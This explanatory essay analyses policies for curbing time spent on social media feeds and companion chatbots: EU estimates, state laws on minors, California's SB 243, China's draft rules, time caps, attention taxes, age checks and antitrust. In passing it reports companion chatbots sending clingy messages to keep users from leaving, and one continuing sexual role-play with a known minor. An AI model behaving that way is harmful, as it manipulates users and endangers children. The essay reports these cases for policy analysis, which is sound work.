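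The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each of roughly 450 million people. If all of it were lost time valued at €10 an hour, it would equal three hours per person a year, or half a minute a day. Some of it is money lost to other unfair practices, so unless the Commission values people's time very low, it can't be expecting a large fall in scrolling.

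### Feeds for minors and companion chatbots

American states have gone further with feeds for children. By late 2025, nine had passed bills regulating minors' use of social media. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from using a minor's personal data to choose what appears in a feed unless a parent agrees. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand while a challenge continued, but on free-speech grounds it blocked a rule about hiding like counts.

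These laws limit a central way that feeds compete, because a company that can't use a child's history is much less able to predict what will hold that child's attention. Facebook's test of a mostly chronological feed reduced use but also let through more untrustworthy content, so a law that removes personalization needs to allow quality filters.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to take steps to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors. Operators must also remind those minors at least every three hours of continuous use that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Users harmed by a violation can sue.

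Most of this concerns safety and has little effect on competition for users' time. The average companion user probably spends well under an hour a day in the app, so only very heavy users would see the three-hour reminder. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision. The law doesn't ban the clingy messages that keep some people talking after they say goodbye.

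China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, a service must let people leave when they ask to and show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Its makers may not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The right to leave is the easiest rule to enforce, since an inspector can test it by saying goodbye to a chatbot and reading the reply. A company's goals are much harder to inspect, and a chatbot trained to increase return visits may create dependence that nobody planned.

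Age limits on companions also take away something that some teenagers value. In interviews and posts quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one said an app had helped with their mental health, "but now I cannot use it because I am still a minor". Others thought the restrictions treated companions as if they were used only for sexual content. Yet one user described a chatbot that continued a sexual role-play after learning that the user was underage. Removing the sexual behaviour while keeping the support would address both complaints, but only if the safeguards work.

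The two kinds of law also leave a gap between them, because rules written for one product at a time will tend to miss people switching between products. A teenager whose feed becomes duller can spend the evening with a chatbot instead, or go back to the feed after losing access to the chatbot.

### Caps on time and user-chosen rankings

Virginia tried to limit time on social media directly, with a law that sets a default limit of one hour a day on each app for users under 16 and lets parents change it. It was due to take effect in January 2026, and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued to block it as a violation of free speech.

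A limit on each app may shift time between apps without reducing the total. Suppose a girl spends two hours a day on TikTok and half an hour each on Instagram and Snapchat. A one-hour cap on each app would take an hour from TikTok, but she could add half an hour to each of the others and still scroll for three hours. Instagram and Snapchat would then gain from a rule meant to reduce overall use.

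A cap on a user's total time would close that gap. In the worked example from Ichihashi and Kim's model, cutting a user's available time from two hours to 30 minutes made two competing platforms less addictive and left the user better off. But someone would have to add up her minutes across every app and device, either by keeping a detailed record of what she does online or by trusting software that she controls.

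Letting users choose how their feeds are ranked is a milder rule. Bursztyn and colleagues mention Mastodon, a non-profit network that they say lets people tune their recommendations, as a possible model for regulation. People would keep their friends and accounts, so they would have less reason to move their time to products the rule doesn't cover. The weakness is again that few people change the settings. Bursztyn and colleagues also suggest that regulators set defaults for the number and type of notifications, which would reach people who leave the settings alone.

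Their most distinctive proposal is to restrict features that mainly make it unpleasant to stay off a platform. For example, TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X blocks them from seeing full threads. Giving them access would weaken the trap without taking anything from existing users, but it would do less to reduce time lost through poor self-control.

### Taxing attention

A tax on use could in principle correct for the harm that users do to non-users, as pollution taxes do for the harm that factories cause. Bursztyn and colleagues think their results support some positive tax, at least among students like theirs. People who stayed on a platform would lose some of the friends they go there to see, but people who were never on it would feel less left out. The economists also ask whether companies could cancel out the tax by paying users.

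Taxing advertising revenue is easier to administer, because companies already record it. Its effect on design is less obvious:

profit = (1 − tax rate) × revenue from attention − cost of attracting it

A tax on advertising revenue discourages expensive ways of attracting attention, such as better videos or costly chatbot replies, but leaves cheap tricks like autoplay profitable. If a new video feature costs $4 million and brings in $5 million of advertising, a 25% tax leaves the company with $3.75 million, so it no longer builds the feature. Autoplay costs almost nothing to switch on, so if it brings in $1 million, the company keeps $750,000 after the tax and still has reason to use it.

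A tax on advertising would favour subscriptions, which may or may not be better for users, and wouldn't apply to a companion app without ads. A higher tax on minutes beyond a daily threshold would be better targeted, but it would require measuring everyone's use. The Education Not Endless Scrolling Act, proposed by the American congressman Jake Auchincloss, would tax social media companies partly for a more modest purpose, to fund education and wellness programmes.

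### Age checks, free expression and large companies

Any rule for children needs a way to recognize them, which can mean checking adults too. ID checks create sensitive records, and estimates of age from a face are sometimes wrong. In Australia, 18% of the children who had kept an account said a platform's check had got their age wrong. A stricter estimate would catch more children but also block more adults who look young. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that many critics of age limits accept that social media can do harm, but object to these side effects or to young people losing a place to talk and find information.

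That second loss underlies much of the opposition on free-expression grounds. Two 15-year-olds, backed by a digital rights group, asked Australia's High Court to block the age limit, and legal challenges were due to be heard in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Restricting autoplay or night-time notifications would interfere less with what people can say or read. It would also need no age checks if it applied to everyone, though legislators find it easier to restrict children than adults.

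Compliance costs favour the largest companies. Meta can spread the cost of an age-check system over billions of users, but a new social network can't. Exempting small companies solves that problem but gives users an unregulated place to go. Evidence from Australia, where few children moved to small apps, suggests that an exemption might be safe at first, as long as companies lose it once they grow.

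### Whether antitrust would help

A company that owns two rival feeds has less reason to make one more gripping, because some of the time that feed gains comes from the other. In the payment experiment, 13.4% of lost Instagram time went to Facebook. If gains come from the same places as losses, every 100 minutes that Instagram adds include about 13 taken from Facebook, so Meta, which owns both, gains only 87. An independent Instagram would gain all 100, which would make its incentive to hold attention about 15% stronger. For Facebook the difference is only about 5%, because a smaller share of the time it gains would come from Instagram.

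Breaking up Meta would therefore intensify this contest only slightly, since TikTok and YouTube already compete with both apps. A breakup could help users more if an independent Instagram tried to attract them with fewer ads or better privacy. But users would have to notice these improvements and care enough to switch, and switching is hard when their friends use another app. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that more platforms alone would free people from the trap, because people could feel obliged to be on all of them.

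Antitrust policy could do more by making it easier to leave a platform. The ACCESS Act, a bill that was still in a US Senate committee when the economists wrote in June, would require online communication services to work with one another. Someone could then quit Instagram and still exchange messages with friends who stayed. Unlike a break-up, this would make it easier to be the first to leave. It also wouldn't require a government to decide how long people should spend online. The bill would help people less if they stay for the videos or talk every night to a companion that exists on only one app.
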